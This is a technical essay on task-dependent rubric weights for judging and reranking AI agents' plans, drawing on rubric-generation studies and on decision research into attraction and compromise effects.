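$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \ \le\ |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context. The second term is the change in its estimate from inferring the wrong context.

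Suppose someone asks an agent to move a database and doesn't mention that it holds patient records. The right weight on speed is 0.2, so A should trail B by 2.4 points. The model would have used 0.3 for patient records, which puts A 1.6 points behind, but it treats the database as a test database and uses 0.6, which puts A 0.8 points ahead. Of the 3.2-point total error, 0.8 comes from misjudging how much speed matters for patient records, and 2.4 comes from assuming the wrong context, which wrongly moves A ahead of B.

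To measure how well models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which of two answers is preferred. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer discusses vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer 90% of the time when the context stated the criterion, but only 75% when the context described the situation and the model had to infer the criterion. A much smaller model trained on such examples reached 98.5% and 96%, respectively. These contexts were written to determine which answer is better, but a real request may contain no such clue.

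### A new rubric for each task

Liang Ding's *AdaRubric* works from the task description alone, whereas the manager in ARCANE questions a stakeholder. The system scores an agent's completed run as follows:

1. A language model writes five criteria, gives them weights that add up to 1, and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5.
2. A program checks that the criteria don't overlap, that the weights add up and that no description is missing. If a second attempt also fails, the system uses a template for that domain.
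3. A judge scores every step of the run on every criterion and estimates how relevant the step is to it.
4. The program combines the steps into one score per criterion, with more influence for relevant and later steps, and takes the weighted sum.
5. A filter rejects any run that scores below a threshold, normally 2.5, on any criterion.

The rubric for booking a hotel gives weights of 0.25 each to searching precisely and filling in the form, 0.20 each to recovering from errors and capturing the confirmation, and 0.10 to avoiding needless actions. The rubric for retrieving supply-chain data gives its largest weights, 0.30 each, to choosing the right software interface and setting its parameters correctly. Neither criterion appears in the hotel rubric, so the two rubrics differ in their criteria at least as much as in their weights.

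Ding compared the scores with those of three experts, who annotated 300 pairs of runs on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. Ding also used each rubric to produce training data for a small model and measured how many web tasks the model then completed.

| Rubric | Correlation with experts | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, generic | 0.51 | 19.1% |
| Fixed, written for the domain | 0.65 | 22.4% |
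| Generated for the task, no filter | 0.75 | 25.2% |
| Generated for the task, with filter | 0.79 | 27.8% |

Ding reports the 0.79 as a gain of 0.15 over the best static baseline, which was GPT-4 judging without any rubric (0.64). The domain template is a more useful comparison. It accounts for half of the improvement over the generic rubric, which suggests that a developer whose agent does one kind of work could get a good part of the benefit from one carefully written list. Ding never changed the weights while keeping the criteria fixed, so the contribution of the weights alone is unknown.

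The filter also does more than vary the weights by task, because a low score on any one criterion is enough to reject a run. Ding justifies this with the example of a run that scores 5 on searching, 5 on extracting and 1 on reasoning. Its total of 3.8 passes a threshold of 3.5 even though the reasoning failed, and Ding proves that no threshold on the total can rule out such cases. The filter keeps only 61.5% of the run pairs. If the 0.79 was measured on just those pairs, some of the improvement may come from dropping the harder ones.

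Ding also inspected 50 cases where the system and the experts disagreed. The most common cause, at 32%, was that the system gave credit for partial progress on tasks where only the final result counted. Better weights wouldn't fix this, because the value of the early steps depends on whether the last one succeeds.

### A bank of criteria

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, learn the criteria in advance and let the request select among them. They started from about 36,600 pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. A language model proposed criteria that would tell the two apart, and the program merged the duplicates into a bank that ended up with 1,024 criteria. Each criterion's weight for a request is a product of two learned numbers:

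$$w_i(x) = \alpha_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for every request. A small neural network calculates the criterion's relevance, $\alpha_i(x)$, from the words of the request, and sets it to exactly zero for most criteria. After each of the first two rounds of training, the system collected the pairs it still ranked wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, had a language model write further near misses, and derived new criteria from them. In use, the system selects six criteria before it sees any answers, and a judge then compares the two answers on each criterion.

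Sun and colleagues tested this on *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of answers with a human-written rubric for each request. The same judge picked the preferred answer in 82.8% of pairs using the bank, 83.1% using the human rubrics, and 59.0% using rubrics it wrote itself.

The weights were essential to this result. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. With only the top criterion, it was 81.5%. On these pairs, one well-chosen criterion was usually enough to predict the preference, and giving five others the same weight made the predictions much less accurate.

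It's less clear that the weights had to depend on the request. Sun and colleagues did not test a version that used the same criteria for every request. They explain that words like "python" lead the system to select criteria about code, but their counts of the selected criteria fit this explanation poorly. Science and coding make up almost half of the benchmark, yet criteria specific to those subjects account for 34 of about 45,700 selections. Safety criteria account for nearly a third of selections, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. The system seems to have relied mostly on criteria that suit many kinds of request.

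Equal accuracy also does not mean that the bank had learned the priorities in the human rubrics. The two disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When one user asked for a polished self-introduction, the bank favored a tidy list of suggestions over the rewritten text because it had no criterion for whether an answer had done what the user asked. In another case, the human rubric rewarded an email for covering topics the user hadn't wanted. The bank may also have had an advantage, since its training data came from a collection that RubricBench draws on too. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the same labeling habits could remain. On three other benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the bank and 87.0% without a rubric.

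### Priorities that shift along the way

The weights can also change during a task. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give emotional support, using a rubric with three permanent headings: understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them act. Before each reply, a generator reads the conversation so far and writes new weights for the headings and new criteria under them.

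For a parent who saw a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, the generator gave understanding a weight of 0.30, feelings 0.45 and action 0.25. For a user with a leaking pipe and a brother who wouldn't answer, it gave understanding 0.30, feelings 0.25 and action 0.45. Suppose two replies tie on understanding, but the first scores 5 on feelings and 3 on action, while the second scores 3 on feelings and 5 on action. The first reply wins by 0.4 points under the parent's weights and loses by 0.4 under the other user's. On average, feelings had the largest weight early in a conversation, and understanding overtook it around the eighth turn.

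Huang and colleagues trained the same small model with several versions of the rubric and scored its conversations with simulated users. The full version scored 91.4 out of 100. Equal weights on the three headings scored 64.2, and a fixed list of six criteria with changing weights scored 41.6, so changing the criteria mattered more than changing the weights. Neither variant was an entirely fixed rubric. Equal weights are only one choice of fixed weights, and fixed weights that emphasized feelings might have done better.

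The evidence from people is weaker. Huang and colleagues collected 166 pairs of replies for which human annotators had chosen a favorite. The generated rubrics scored the favorite higher in 59.4% of pairs and lower in 29.1%, with ties in the rest. For an earlier version of the generator, which had not yet learned from human preferences, the figures were 47.6% and 28.3%. The difference between versions was moderate here but much larger with the simulated users, where models trained on the earlier version's rubrics scored 28.2 and those trained on the later version's scored 91.4. The simulated score is therefore a poor measure of how closely the weights follow people's priorities.

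*Co-ReAct* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do research on the web. Before each use of a tool, a generator reads the question and everything the agent has done, and writes a short weighted rubric for the next action. The agent uses the rubric to propose an action, and a separate model checks the proposal. If the weighted share of criteria it meets is too low, the agent gets one more try. In a question about DepthCrafter, a system that estimates depth in videos, the rubric for the third step gave a weight of 0.5 to opening the primary source, 0.3 to comparing two named rivals and 0.2 to keeping to 2024. The agent proposed another search, which failed the check. It then opened the paper, which contained a fact that an agent without rubrics got wrong.

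To train the generator, Kang and colleagues had three language models rank four possible actions at each of 29,866 decision points, and rewarded rubrics that reproduced the combined ranking. On scientific questions, a small agent scored 72.8 without rubrics, 72.4 with rubrics from an untrained generator, and 74.8 with the full method. The untrained approach did help a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved by 4.4% on another benchmark. But Kang and colleagues didn't compare these results with a fixed rubric, and a good one with a second try might have produced some of the same gain.

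A reranker that chooses a whole plan at the start has a further problem if its weights shift later. An agent might begin plan A when speed has the larger weight, but by halfway through, ease of reversal might outweigh speed. Switching to plan B then could leave the company worse off than following either plan from the beginning.

### Whether any choice could be fitted

If every task may have its own weights, the model can fit almost any choice. Under the model, an engineer who picks A must weight speed above one half for that task, and one who picks B must weight it below one half. Only choosing a dominated plan would contradict the model, so a thousand choices on a thousand tasks could all fit without showing whether people use weighted sums. Pitis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the context specifies which answer is preferred. Judging within the context is then trivial,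 but inferring the context is as hard as writing the answer.

Several comparisons under one task remove this freedom. Suppose the engineer with the patient records picks B over A, which puts the weight on speed below 1/2. The engineer also picks a plan scoring (9, 3) over one scoring (5, 5), which puts that weight above 1/3. The model then predicts that the engineer will prefer (4, 9) to (8, 2), because the opposite choice requires a weight above 7/11. If the engineer picks (8, 2), no single set of weights fits all three choices.

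The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of criteria. With two criteria, each comparison has a threshold like those above, and ten different thresholds divide the possible weights into 11 ranges. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers can then fit. In general, *n* comparisons on *K* criteria allow at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \binom{n}{i}$$

patterns out of $2^n$. For a rubric with five criteria, the usual number in *AdaRubric*, four comparisons may rule out nothing at all. Ten comparisons still allow up to 386 patterns, or 38%, but twenty allow at most 0.6%. Anyone who runs such a test has to settle beforehand what counts as the same task. Otherwise a contradiction can always be explained away by saying that the context changed between two questions.

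The model can also be tested by fixing the weights before anyone sees the choices. RubricBench has only one pair of answers per request, so someone who knew the preferred answer could nearly always find weights to match. But its annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, so a rubric can fail to predict the preferred one.

Pitis and colleagues combined the two approaches. They invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. One model then inferred a profile from some of those choices, and another used that profile to predict the rest. Accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. A single profile, used as context, could therefore help predict choices on many unrelated requests. Real people may be less consistent than a language model following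 a written profile.

### Errors in generated rubrics

Even if people use a weighted sum for each task, a generated rubric may contain the wrong criteria. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how often wrong criteria matter. They kept pairs of answers that were likely to mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was much longer or better formatted. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human-written rubric.

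| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Writing a rubric helped every judge, but judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric. The human criteria had no numerical weights, so this advantage came from which criteria were included. Depending on the method, generated rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled. It reached 75% when given two randomly chosen human criteria per request, and 85% with eight.

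In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and define a subset it could handle. The generated rubric required specific libraries and assumed full coverage was possible, so the judge preferred an answer that presented a partial converter as complete. Reweighting the generated criteria would not have added the missing criterion about feasibility.

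These pairs were chosen to be hard, and labs have since released stronger models, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use today. But generated rubrics can also lower a judge's scores on easier material. On the three other benchmarks Sun and colleagues used, their judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

A good rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow its priorities either. One human rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria, as if all five were equally important. In another case, it noted that an answer lacked the complete, usable code that the rubric required, but chose that answer for its better explanation. A reranker can avoid this error by asking the judge only whether each criterion is met and having the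 program apply the weights.

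## Attraction and compromise effects from the other options

Even when its weights suit the task, a rubric scores each plan independently of the others. With the original weights for the database move, plan A (8 on speed, 4 on ease of reversal) beats plan B (4 and 8), whatever other plans the agent drafts. But people's choices often depend on what else is available, and even an option that almost nobody wants can change which of the others they choose.

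Two conditions make precise what it would mean for the other options not to matter. For a group of people, researchers state the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that a third option shouldn't affect the preference between two others, in terms of shares. Let $P(A \mid S)$ be the share of people who choose A from the set *S*. Then for any two sets *S* and *T* that both contain A and B,

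$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(B \mid T)}$$

Regularity is weaker. It requires only that adding options never raise the share of an option that was already there. If *T* contains everything in *S*, then

$$P(A \mid T) \le P(A \mid S)$$

Suppose 60% of engineers choose A and 40% choose B, and a new plan then attracts 10% of them. Under IIA, A and B must keep their 60:40 ratio, so they end up with 54% and 36%. A split of 60%, 30% and 10% violates IIA but satisfies regularity. An increase in A's share to 65% would violate both.

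### Why separate scores can't reverse A and B

Any rule that scores each plan on its own satisfies IIA. Suppose the score $S(x)$ of plan *x* depends on that plan and the task but not on the other plans. If $S(A) > S(B)$, adding a plan changes neither score, so A still ranks above B. The new plan may beat them both, but B can't win because A still scores higher.

The proof doesn't depend on how a rubric combines its criteria, so it covers a rubric that takes square roots before adding, a rubric with gates, the Choquet integral, and a language model that reads each plan in a separate context window and gives it one overall mark. More elaborate scoring therefore doesn't help here. The exceptions are rules that let the candidates affect one another's scores, such as stretching each scale to fit the worst and best plan in the current set.

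### A dominated plan and an extreme plan

Suppose the agent drafts a third plan that scores (3, 7). Like B, it runs the old and new databases side by side, but it takes longer and is slightly harder to undo, so B dominates it. A doesn't dominate it, because the new plan is easier to undo than A. In the attraction effect, adding such an option, often called a decoy, tends to move people towards the option that dominates it, which here is B.

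Now suppose that the third plan scores (1, 10) instead. It shifts traffic so gradually that the company can immediately undo any step, and neither A nor B dominates it. B was the slow, cautious plan, but it now lies between the other two on both criteria. People tend to move towards an option that has become the middle one, which is called the compromise effect, so the new third plan also favors B.

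With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted sum gives 4.6 to either extra plan. It puts that plan last, and A still wins.

### The founding experiments

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and TV sets, each described by two features. In one beer problem, a six-pack for $1.80 had a quality rating of 50 and one for $2.60 had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, so it was dominated by the first beer but not by the second, which cost more.

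Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding one raised the dominating option's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, and one car's share went from 44% to 66%. The gain was 13 points when the decoy was worse only on the dominating option's weaker feature, as in the beer example. It was 8 points when the decoy was worse on both features, as (3, 7) is compared with B, and 4 points when it was worse only on the stronger feature.

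These figures compare different groups of students. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys, and for them the difference was only 3 points (56% with a decoy and 53% without). Huber and colleagues suspect that many repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the attraction effect with 372 marketing students and also predicted and found the compromise effect. A $1.90 beer won 31% of choices against a better one that cost $2.80. When there was a third beer, the $1.90 beer's share was 43% if it dominated the third beer and 19% if the $2.80 beer did. Simonson tested for compromise with calculators in which more functions came with a higher risk of repair. The 16-function calculator won 48% of choices as the middle option of three and 26% as an end option. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5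 percentage points higher when it was the compromise, and the gain was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

In the best-known example, from Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context*, people saw pictures and descriptions of real cameras from a store catalog. One group of 106 split evenly between a camera for $169.99 and one for $239.99. A second group of 115 could also choose a camera for $469.99, and 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, 72% chose the middle one, compared with 50% in the first group.

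Simonson and Tversky got the same pattern when everyone had looked through five cameras before choosing. This makes it less likely that the longer list changed people's choices by telling them something useful, such as that $239.99 isn't much for a good camera. In a similar check on the attraction effect, all participants first studied five microwave ovens, and adding a less attractive Panasonic still raised the better Panasonic's share from 43% to 60%.

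A middle option can take more share from one extreme than from the other. In a choice between cassette players for $39.99 and $149.99, 51% of people chose the cheaper one and 49% the more expensive one. When the options also included a $64.99 player, the cheapest player's share fell to 9%, while the most expensive kept 43%. Simonson and Tversky found this pattern in several choices between quality and price. They speculate that people see quality as the goal of a purchase and price as a means to it, so the lowest quality bothers them more than the highest price. Likewise, an engineer who sees safety as the goal and time as a means to it might turn against a fast, risky plan, but not a slow, safe one, when a middle plan is added.

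### What differences between people can explain

The experiments mostly measured what share of a group chose each option, and a group can violate IIA even if everyone in it uses a fixed rubric. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019), in *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, retell an example by Debreu. A listener choosing between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of a Beethoven symphony picks Debussy with probability 3/5. The listener is then also offered an equally good recording of the same symphony under another conductor. IIA implies that the probability of choosing Debussy falls to 3/7. Intuitively it should stay at 3/5, with the two Beethoven recordings dividing the rest.

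If 60% of listeners preferred Debussy and 40% preferred Beethoven, adding a second Beethoven recording that split the Beethoven listeners evenly would change the ratio of Debussy to the first Beethoven recording from 3:2 to 3:1, although no listener had changed their mind. An agent that drafts a near copy of a plan could split that plan's supporters in the same way.

But a group of people with fixed rubrics can't violate regularity. Anyone who picks B from a larger set ranks it above everything else there, and so above everything else in the smaller set too. Adding a plan can therefore take supporters away from B but never bring it new ones. The same reasoning applies to a single judge whose scores vary between runs, as long as the variation doesn't depend on which other plans are present.

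Fixed weights give more exact predictions for the database plans. If the engineers' weights on speed are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the rest on ease of reversal, Plan A wins for engineers whose speed weight is above 0.5. The extreme plan (1, 10) beats B for engineers whose speed weight is below 0.4.

| Plans offered | A | B | Added plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | – |
| A, B and the dominated plan (3, 7) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
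| A, B and the extreme plan (1, 10) | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Adding the dominated plan changes nothing, since no positive weights favor it. The extreme plan takes all its support from its neighbor, B, which is the opposite of the compromise effect. Simonson and Tversky call the general version of this pattern the betweenness inequality. Under plausible conditions, if everyone has fixed values, a new extreme option should take relatively more support from the middle option than from the option at the far end.

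These predictions show which results a mixture of tastes could produce. It couldn't produce the attraction effect, in which a new option raises the share of an existing one. The share choosing Simonson's $1.90 beer rose from 31% to 43%, and no mixture of fixed weights, or of any other fixed rankings, allows an increase. Individual results are sometimes weak. For example, when Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, adding an ugly pen raised the elegant pen's share from 36% to 46%, which isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. But repeated shifts in the same direction across many products are hard to put down to chance.

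The camera study needs a different argument, because the middle camera's rise from 50% to 57% is small enough to be chance. If its true share didn't rise and preferences were fixed, the people who abandoned the cheapest camera must have moved to the most expensive one. Nearly everyone who bought the $469.99 camera would then have chosen the $169.99 camera rather than the middle one if those had been the only two options. Some people may have such preferences, but it's hard to believe that they made up almost all the buyers of the most expensive camera.

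In Simonson's experiment with calculator batteries, listing a third battery that nobody could buy changed how people chose between the other two. Everyone chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When no third battery was listed, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share was 66% when the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours with no risk of corrosion, and 40% when it lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk. If preferences were fixed, the share would be the same each time, apart from chance. Simonson had also told everyone the range of values on the market, which makes it less likely that they learned much from the extra listing.

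So some people's preferences must depend on the other options, but the shares don't show how many. A rise of 12 points means that at least 12% of people choose differently, and the rest may be unaffected.

### Values that depend on comparisons

To represent such people, a model has to let an option's value depend on the other options. *Choice in Context* contains evidence that choices are influenced both by the options on offer now, as in the camera study, and by options people saw earlier. In one experiment on earlier options, participants first chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. For half of them, each extra coupon cost about $5 in cash, and for the other half about $15. Everyone then faced the same choices at $10 per coupon. After the $5 offers, 73% took the gift with more cash, compared with 47% after the $15 offers.

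*Context-Dependent Preferences*, which Tversky and Simonson published a year later, adds the two influences together. The value of option *x* in a set *S* is

$$V(x, S) = \sum_{k} w_k v_k(x) + \theta \sum_{y \ne x} R(x, y)$$

The first part is the familiar weighted sum, except that the weights may depend on options seen earlier. The second part compares *x* with every other option in the set, and *θ* determines how much these comparisons matter. The relative advantage of *x* over *y* is

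$$R(x, y) = \frac{\text{adv}(x, y)}{\text{adv}(x, y) + \text{dis}(x, y)}$$

where adv adds up the criteria on which *x* is better and dis adds up those on which it is worse. Large disadvantages count more than in proportion, so a shortfall of six points is more than twice as bad as one of three.

For an engineer who weights the criteria equally, A and B tie at 6 points each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a lead counts as its size in points and a shortfall as its size squared.

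| Comparison | Ahead by | Behind by | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| B with A | 4 | 4 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| A with the dominated plan | 5 | 3 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| B with the dominated plan | 2 | 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| A with the extreme plan | 7 | 6 | 7/43 = 0.16 |
| B with the extreme plan | 3 | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

B gains more than A from either addition, so it wins both times. Adding the dominated plan helps B more because B has no disadvantage compared with it. Adding the extreme plan also helps B more, because B differs from it only moderately, whereas A is far behind it on ease of reversal.

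Only the compromise effect depends on the extra penalty for large shortfalls. If shortfalls counted in proportion to their size, A would get 5/8 from the comparison with the dominated plan and B would still get 1, so the dominated plan would still favor B. The result is different for an extreme plan that scores (2, 10), which this engineer rates equal to A and B. A is six points ahead of it on one criterion and six behind on the other, while B is two ahead and two behind, so both would get 0.5 if shortfalls counted in proportion. With squared shortfalls, A gets 0.14 and B, the middle option, gets 0.33.

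*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) derives context effects from a simpler formula, which has no weights and no separate penalty:

$$V(x; X) = \sum_{n} \sum_{y \ne x} \frac{x_n}{x_n + y_n}$$

Here $x_n$ is the option's score on criterion *n*, and *X* is the set of options. The formula compares two options at a time on a single criterion, as eye-tracking studies suggest people usually do. With only A and B available, each gets 8/12 + 4/12 = 1. Adding the dominated plan puts B ahead by 2.10 to 2.09, and adding the extreme plan instead puts B ahead by 2.24 to 2.17. The formula favors the middle option because the fraction levels off as a score rises, so a very high score on one criterion doesn't fully make up for a very low one on the other.

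### Attraction without compromise

A model may explain the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (October 2026) prove this in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* for a rule that uses only the order of the options on each criterion. With three options, the best on a criterion gets 3 points, the next 2 and the worst 1. The rule averages each option's points across the criteria, weighting each criterion by the attention a person gives it. People are more likely to choose an option with a higher average.

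If an engineer's attention is 0.6 to speed and 0.4 to ease of reversal, the rank points come to these totals:

| Plans offered | A | B | Added plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.6 | 1.4 | – |
| A, B and the dominated plan | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| A, B and the extreme plan | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Adding the dominated plan puts B ahead of A, although the engineer's attention hasn't changed. The dominated plan ranks between A and B on ease of reversal, so B's lead over A on that criterion grows from one rank to two. It ranks last on speed, so A's lead over B there is still only one rank.

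Adding the extreme plan can't put B in first place under this rule. B comes second on both criteria, so it gets 2 rank points on each, while A gets 3 and 1 and the extreme plan gets 1 and 3. B's total is therefore halfway between the other two and can't exceed both, however much attention each criterion gets. This means the rule could never produce the 57% for the middle camera. Basu Mallik and colleagues note that a rule would have to use the ranks non-linearly to do that.

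The rule has other weaknesses as a description of how people choose. In the second row, the dominated plan gets 23% of the points, but hardly anyone in the experiments chose a dominated option. B overtakes A, but its share falls from 47% to 40%, so the example violates IIA but not regularity. On the other hand, Basu Mallik and colleagues use a strict definition of the compromise effect, in which the middle option must become the most popular. Under Simonson's looser definition, B does gain slightly on A, rising from 88% of A's total to 91%.

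*Pairwise Attribute Normalization* shows that a single formula can produce both effects if it is curved. But evidence for one effect isn't necessarily evidence for the other, and Simonson's experiments suggest that they have partly different causes. Simonson told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons. This increased the attraction effect by an average of 17 points but the compromise effect by only 2.6, which wasn't significant. When 100 other students predicted how a class would react, they expected choosing either a dominating option or a compromise to attract less criticism, but only the dominating option to be easier to justify.

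Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want look for a reason to choose, and dominance provides one that doesn't depend on taste. One participant in a think-aloud study had rated the importance of distance at 10 and variety at 4, and first picked the nearest of three supermarkets. The participant then noticed that supermarket C had more items than the other remaining option and was half a mile closer than it, and concluded, "so I will change my decision and choose C". An engineer who has to defend a migration plan to colleagues could easily reason the same way.

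### The dispute over robustness

In 2014, Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued that the attraction effect may be limited to artificial descriptions in which every feature is a number, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2. It usually didn't occur when people tasted a drink or when a photograph showed the quality of a hotel room and only the price was a number. They questioned whether the effect has much practical importance.

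Some earlier results count against a strict version of this claim. Simonson and Tversky let people handle samples of paper towels and facial tissues. When the set included a poor towel, 63% chose the good towel and 28% chose the good tissue. When it included a poor tissue instead, 52% chose the good towel and 42% chose the good tissue. The poor product increased the share of people choosing the better one of its kind, even though they could feel the difference in quality.

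Huber, Payne and Puto replied to the criticism in the same year. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, summarize the conditions under which the reply expects the effect to be weak or absent:

- people already strongly prefer one of the two main options
- they find it hard to notice that one option dominates another
- they differ in how much weight they give the features
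- they strongly like or dislike the decoy itself

Each of these four conditions is reasonable, but together they make the effect hard to refute, since a critic's experiment will often violate at least one. Trendl and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a study to meet all four, using real films as the options. They found an effect of almost exactly zero and concluded that the effect may be limited to stylized materials.

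Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, reported attraction and compromise effects in a perceptual task, where people judge what they see and tastes play no part. But when Spektor and colleagues arranged rectangles in a triangle instead of a row, the attraction effect reversed, and a decoy made people less likely to choose the rectangle it was meant to help.

Rath and colleagues propose that many of the failed decoys weren't truly dominated by only one option. Suppose people have to find the rectangle with the largest area. One is 10 wide and 5 high, another is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If we compare width and height separately, only the first rectangle dominates the decoy. But the task is to compare areas, and the decoy has an area of 40 while the other two each have an area of 50, so it is equally inferior to both.

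The database plans can have the same problem. An engineer who has already settled on equal weights values the third plan (3, 7) at 5 and A and B at 6 each. The third plan is equally inferior to both, so it gives this engineer no reason to favor B. The attraction effect occurs only when someone can see that B beats the third plan but has trouble comparing that plan with A.

Rath and colleagues tested their idea with star shapes, asking people which one would need the least sand to fill out into a square. When people saw two shapes at a time, they correctly rejected the decoy more often when it was paired with the shape it resembled than with the other shape. The difference was 18 points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. Other participants chose among three shapes arranged in a triangle. Of the choices that went to the two main shapes, 53.7% were for the star the decoy was meant to help, where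 50% would mean no effect. The figure for rectangles was 50.0%, which shows neither an attraction effect nor the earlier reversal.

This supports the idea that dominance has to be lopsided, but the task with stars was also different and harder, so something else may have caused the difference. The effect was small even under conditions designed to produce it. Rath and colleagues didn't use films, so their explanation for Trendl and colleagues' zero effect is still a conjecture.

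A later experiment kept the options the same but changed which ones participants could compare. In *A Self-directed Expanded Judgment Paradigm*, Rath, Srivastava and Srinivasan blurred all three options on the screen and let participants reveal two at a time. On each trial, they disabled one of the three possible pairs and equalized how long participants saw each option before the final choice.

| Comparison that people couldn't make | Share of the option the decoy was meant to help |
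|---|---|
| Decoy with the rival option | 57.2% |
| The two main options with each other | 52.0% |
| Decoy with the option that dominates it | 42.0% |

People favored the dominating option when they could see that it was better than the decoy, but favored the rival when they could see only that the rival was better than the decoy. The study had only 20 participants, and the reversal in the last row was an exploratory finding, but the difference between the first and last rows was large and in the direction the researchers had predicted. This pattern would explain why small changes in layout can remove or reverse the effect, since layout influences which options people compare.

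How plans are presented may therefore matter as much as the plans themselves. Numerical descriptions, such as a table of scores from 0 to 10, have produced the attraction effect most reliably, and such a table makes dominance easy to see. An engineer who reads three plans of several pages each may never notice that one is worse than another on every criterion.

### How often an agent drafts such plans

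None of these experiments used plans from an AI agent, but we can roughly estimate how often the other plans could matter. Suppose an agent drafts three plans whose scores on speed and ease of reversal are independent, with no ties. If we list the plans from fastest to slowest, their ranks on ease of reversal can come in six equally likely orders.

| Ranks on ease of reversal, from fastest plan to slowest | What the set contains | Chance |
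|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 1, 3, 2 | One plan that dominates both others | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | One plan that both others dominate | 1/6 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | One plan that only one other dominates | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | A middle plan between two extremes | 1/6 |

A third of the sets can therefore produce an attraction effect, and a sixth can produce a compromise effect. With five independent criteria, these shares fall to about 14% and 1%, because one plan must dominate another, or lie between two others, on all five.

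Drafting more plans produces more dominated ones. Among eight plans, an average of 5.3 are dominated with two criteria, 1.3 with five, and about 0.05 with ten. Huber and colleagues also expected dominance to have less influence when there are more options or features, because people would find it harder to recognize.

Real plans won't be independent in this way. If one plan is more careful than another, it will probably score higher on most criteria, which makes dominance more common than in the calculation. Asking the agent for distinct strategies, as GRASP does, probably has the opposite effect, because more of the plans will trade one criterion against another. Pass/fail items make dominance more likely, since two plans often get the same result on most of them. An agent that drafts eight plans might well write plan B twice, once without a log of the changes. An engineer could easily see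 which version is better, even with a ten-item rubric, but would still find it hard to compare either version with plan A.

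## Whether a reranker should copy these effects

If people choose plan B more often when the agent has also drafted a slightly worse version of B, a developer might conclude that a reranker should favor B in that situation too. The argument has two premises:

1. A reranker should reproduce human judgments about which plan is best.
2. Those judgments depend on which other plans are on offer.

It follows that the reranker's order should depend on the other plans, which rules out scoring each plan separately.

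The experiments support the claim about people, at least for some people under some conditions. But the conclusion doesn't establish which other plans should affect a comparison. An engineer who sees eight drafts may compare A and B differently from one who sees three, and the agent decides how many to write. In many systems, the agent carries out the winner immediately and the engineer never sees a list. The developer then has no human judgment of that list to reproduce and has to guess what the engineer would have said.

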